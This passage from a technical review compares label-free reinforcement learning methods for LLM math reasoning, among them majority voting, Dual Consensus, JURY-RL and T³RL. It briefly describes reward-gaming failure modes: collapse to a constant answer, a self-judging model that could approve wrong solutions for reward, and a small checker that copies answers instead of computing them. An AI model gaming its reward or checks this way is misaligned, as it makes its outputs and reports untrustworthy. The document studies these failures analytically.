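The slow teacher did better than the fixed one because its labels improved. On the training questions, the accuracy of its votes rose steadily, while the fixed teacher's stayed flat and the policy's own votes rose briefly before falling almost to zero. A fully collapsed model couldn't reach the scores in the first row, so they must come from before that collapse was complete, and they understate the difference in stability.

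It's less clear that version I works because it exchanges labels between wordings. Zhang and colleagues also trained on both wordings while labeling each wording's rollouts by their own majority vote. On the MATH training set, this produced about two thirds of version I's gain over ordinary majority voting for Qwen3-8B-Base and nearly 60% for the Llama model. Much of the accuracy gain may come from having more questions.

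A constant answer is still an optimal policy under version II, because the teacher eventually follows the policy. The published runs lasted roughly 300 steps of 128 questions, or about 38,000 questions. He et al. kept an ordinary majority run stable for longer than that by tuning its settings. The slow teacher postpones the collapse, but a longer run would be needed to tell whether it prevents collapse altogether.

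Rewording doesn't reliably protect coverage either. In tests by Chen and colleagues, average pass@k was about one point higher with version I than with a majority reward on two models, and 1.5 points lower on a third. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, average pass@k was lower after training with either method than before training.

### A second voter made by unlearning

Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, create a second voter from the current policy. At each step, the policy first writes 16 rollouts. A temporary copy then takes one small training step that makes its likeliest tokens less likely, and writes another 16. The pseudo-label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its two vote shares, *p*₀ and *p*₁:

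$$S(a)=\frac{2\,p_0(a)\,p_1(a)}{p_0(a)+p_1(a)}$$

Suppose that 60% of the policy's rollouts answer 99, 30% answer 69, and the other 10% are spread over other answers, while the altered copy answers 99 15% of the time and 69 25% of the time. The scores are 0.24 for 99 and 0.27 for 69, so the minority answer, 69, becomes the label. It earns a reward of 1, the policy's majority answer earns 0.5, and anything else earns 0. The advantages are then +1.33 for 69, −0.33 for 99 and −2 for the rest. The old majority answer therefore becomes less likely only slowly, but rare answers still get a heavy penalty.

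The method depends on correct answers surviving the unlearning step better than wrong ones. Du, Cao and colleagues prove that their label beats a majority vote, but their proof assumes this. The unlearning step itself does not distinguish a popular wrong answer from a popular right one. Du, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that both voters can agree on the same wrong answer. Once a model has collapsed to a constant answer, one small unlearning step is unlikely to change that answer.

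After training on DAPO-14k, average accuracy over eight benchmarks was as follows, in per cent:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 27.8 | 46.4 | 50.2 |
| Co-rewarding I | 30.6 | 46.7 | 50.2 |
| Co-rewarding II | 29.3 | 47.0 | 50.0 |
| Dual Consensus | 31.4 | 47.4 | 50.9 |
| Correct answers | 31.5 | 47.8 | 53.5 |

Little of the gain comes from the second voter's effect on the label. When Du, Cao and colleagues took the label from the policy's own majority and kept the rest of the method, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell only from 56.3% to 56.0%. The method is sensitive to the size of the unlearning step, and making that step about three times larger reduced the average to 50.5%. The main results cover only pass@1, which doesn't measure whether the method preserves rare correct answers.

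The slow teacher's advantage over majority voting almost disappeared in this comparison on the two Qwen models. One possible reason is that TTRL scored well here. If its runs didn't collapse during the two passes through the data, a more stable source of labels would have helped little.

### Letting a proof decide

All the methods so far get their labels from some version of the same model. JURY-RL, by Chen and colleagues, uses the vote only to propose an answer. Other models then try to prove the answer in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof:

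1. One model translates the question and the proposed answer into a formal statement, in up to eight attempts.
2. Another checks that a translation means the same as the original.
3. A third tries up to 16 times to write a proof, and Lean accepts or rejects each attempt.

In JURY-RL, if Lean accepts a proof of the majority answer, rollouts with that answer earn 1 and the others earn 0, as under a majority reward. If Lean doesn't accept a proof, the majority answer gets no positive reward, even if all the rollouts agree on it. SCRL instead withholds its positive reward when a vote is weak.

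Giving every rollout zero would stop training on unproved questions, so JURY-RL has a fallback reward called ResZero. Let α be the majority's share of the group and *z*ᵢ the share of the *other* minority rollouts that give the same answer as rollout *i*. With *z̄* as the average of *z*ᵢ over the minority, the reward is

$$r_i=\begin{cases}c\alpha^2-c\alpha & \text{majority answer}\\ \alpha(z_i-\bar z)+c\alpha^2 & \text{any other answer}\end{cases}$$

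The constant *c* is 0.01 in the experiments. The rewards in a group add up to zero because the bonus *c*α² for every response balances the penalty on the majority. The table shows the advantages for two groups of eight in which the most common answer, 99, is wrong and has no proof.

| Group | Answer | Majority reward | Fallback reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five 99, two 69, one 59 | 99 | +0.77 | −0.03 |
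| | 69 | −1.29 | +1.20 |
| | 59 | −1.29 | −2.26 |
| Seven 99, one 69 | 99 | +0.38 | −0.38 |
| | 69 | −2.65 | +2.65 |

In the first group, the fallback is mostly a vote among the losing answers. It favours the runner-up and has little effect on the leader. It would penalize the single answer just as heavily if that answer were right. In the second group, the fallback exactly reverses the majority reward, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies the small penalty until it determines the whole update.

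This is why the constant *c* matters even though it is small. When Chen and colleagues set it to zero, the number of different answers per problem fell sharply during training. Without *c*, every rollout in a group like the second one, which is close to collapse, would get zero reward. The fallback doesn't help when all eight rollouts give the same unproved answer, because every reward is then zero and nothing pushes the model away from that answer.

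### Accuracy and coverage with JURY-RL

Chen and colleagues trained three models on the MATH training set. Each cell below gives average accuracy followed by average pass@k, both in per cent, on five mathematics benchmarks. The value of *k* ranges from 4 to 16 depending on the benchmark. The accuracies are simple means of the published scores. The last two rows keep the proof check but replace the fallback.

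| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.2 / 49.6 | 27.6 / 46.3 | 29.7 / 56.8 |
| Majority | 34.9 / 52.5 | 31.4 / 42.2 | 43.1 / 61.5 |
| Correct answers | 38.7 / 55.4 | 32.0 / 45.5 | 48.4 / 62.5 |
| JURY-RL | 39.1 / 59.4 | 32.8 / 48.5 | 46.9 / 64.0 |
| Proof check, zero fallback | 36.1 / 48.0 | 31.1 / 44.3 | 45.7 / 61.4 |
| Proof check, majority fallback | 26.7 / 30.8 | 31.0 / 43.3 | 31.3 / 34.6 |

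JURY-RL had the highest pass@k on all three models, higher even than training with correct answers. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the number of different answers per problem also stayed high throughout training with JURY-RL, but fell with the majority reward. Token entropy is less informative here, because Chen and colleagues report that it settled at similar levels whether the prover had few or many attempts.

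The proof check alone didn't produce this variety. When the fallback was set to zero, pass@k was below the untrained model's in two of three cases. At that setting, training uses only questions where the model's most common answer already has a proof, so it mainly reinforces what the model can already do. A nonzero fallback raised pass@k by 2.6 to 11.4 points.

The method in the last row rewards the majority answer with or without a proof, so its scores should match those of ordinary majority voting. They are lower, by up to 27 points of pass@k on Qwen2.5-7B. Chen and colleagues attribute this to faster collapse, but the two rewards are identical under their own formula. The gap must come from chance, the choice of checkpoint or an undocumented difference in the code. Single runs near a collapse can evidently differ widely, so some of JURY-RL's smaller leads could be noise.

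### A proof of the wrong statement

Lean doesn't accept invalid proofs, but the translation can be wrong. In the pencil problem, a model might translate the proposed answer 99 as 7 × 12 + 15 = 99, which is true and easy to prove but doesn't describe the problem. On the training set, 84.5% of the answers that passed the whole process were correct, and 88.0% of the correct answers passed. When a 72-billion-parameter language model acted as judge instead, those figures were 75.9% and 96.1%.

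In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, the share of questions whose majority answer was proved rose from 53.0% to 70.7%. If the precision stayed the same, wrong answers earned full reward on about 8% of questions at the start and 11% at the end. The method also makes errors on correct majority answers that lack a proof, because these go to the fallback, which pushes the model away from them.

A model that answered 1 to every question would gain little from these mistakes, because it would need false proofs of that answer on most questions. The process can still miss a correct minority answer when the majority is wrong. This happened on 7.6% of questions at the start, 9.3% at the peak and 5.4% at the end. Trying to prove the second and third most common answers as well didn't improve accuracy, probably because most groups with a wrong majority contained no correct answer.

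### Giving checked answers more votes

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker but simpler check. In its method, T³RL, a language model reads each rollout and writes a short Python program to recompute the answer from the question. If the program's output matches the rollout's answer, that rollout gets five votes instead of one. For example, if five rollouts answered 99 and two answered 69, and only the two 69s matched their programs' output, 69 would win by ten votes to five.

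The reward is otherwise the same as TTRL's, so it still pushes the model towards a single answer per question. Giving the same answer to every question also remains an optimal policy. If every rollout answers 1 and no program confirms it, each rollout still counts as one vote, so 1 wins and every rollout earns the full reward. The check can prevent this only while some rollouts still give answers that it confirms.

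T³RL scored higher than TTRL in all 15 combinations of five models and three benchmarks. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.8% with TTRL and 20.8% with T³RL, a difference of one and a half questions out of 30. Liao and colleagues report no pass@k. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, T³RL instead checked answers with a program that tests logical constraints. Accuracy was 52.1% before training, 48.6% with TTRL and 78.5% with T³RL.

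For each of the three models tested, fewer than 40% of the rollouts the checker approved were correct. The checker still helps because approved rollouts are correct more often than the others, but giving them extra weight in the vote worked better than counting only them. A checker with half a billion parameters often copied the rollout's answer into a print command without calculating anything. Using it lowered average accuracy from TTRL's 15.7% to 14.3%.

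Liao and colleagues also let the model check its own rollouts. With self-checking, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 16.7% on AIME 2024, and its gain was less than a fifth of the gain with an outside checker. But Qwen3-4B scored 39.8% with self-checking and 40.0% with an outside checker.

### When the model judges its own work

He and colleagues tested self-verification on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. If the numbers are 4, 7 and 25 and the target is 72, one solution is (25 − 7) × 4. Finding it may take many attempts, but checking it takes two calculations. They hope this difference makes a model's judgement of a finished solution more trustworthy than its agreement with itself.

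He et al. class self-verification as an external reward because it depends on the puzzle's arithmetic rather than the model's confidence. In their results, reward accuracy fell around step 200 and then recovered, and performance kept improving without the rise and fall typical of majority rewards. They describe the evidence as preliminary.

However, the model is still its own judge. It could get more reward by approving wrong solutions, and the dip in reward accuracy shows that its judgements can get worse during training. It is uncertain why they recovered. Arithmetic on a few small numbers is also unusually easy to check, and a short program could do it without error, so success on Countdown is weak evidence that a model can judge a long proof or an argument.

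### Costs and tasks without a check

Frozen labels require the least computation of these methods, since they need only one round of voting. Dual Consensus and both versions of Co-rewarding generate about twice as many responses per question as ordinary majority training with the same group size. For Qwen2.5-7B, a training step takes about 100 seconds with known answers and about 300 seconds with JURY-RL when none of the answers has come up before. Later steps are faster because the program stores earlier results.

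Checking can also reduce computation if it makes each vote more informative. T³RL with 16 rollouts per question used 60% fewer tokens, even counting the checker's, than TTRL with 64. It also scored higher on AIME 2024, at 20.0% compared with 15.8%.

Formal checking is hardest to apply to the problems where majority votes are least reliable. The translator in JURY-RL produced a valid formal statement for 95.4% of MATH-500 problems but only 66.7% of AIME 2025 problems. Running a program can confirm a number or test code, but it can't establish whether an essay is persuasive or a historical explanation is right. For such tasks, a developer can still freeze the labels or use a slow teacher, but those labels come from the model's own answers. They can make training more stable, but they don't add evidence of what is correct.
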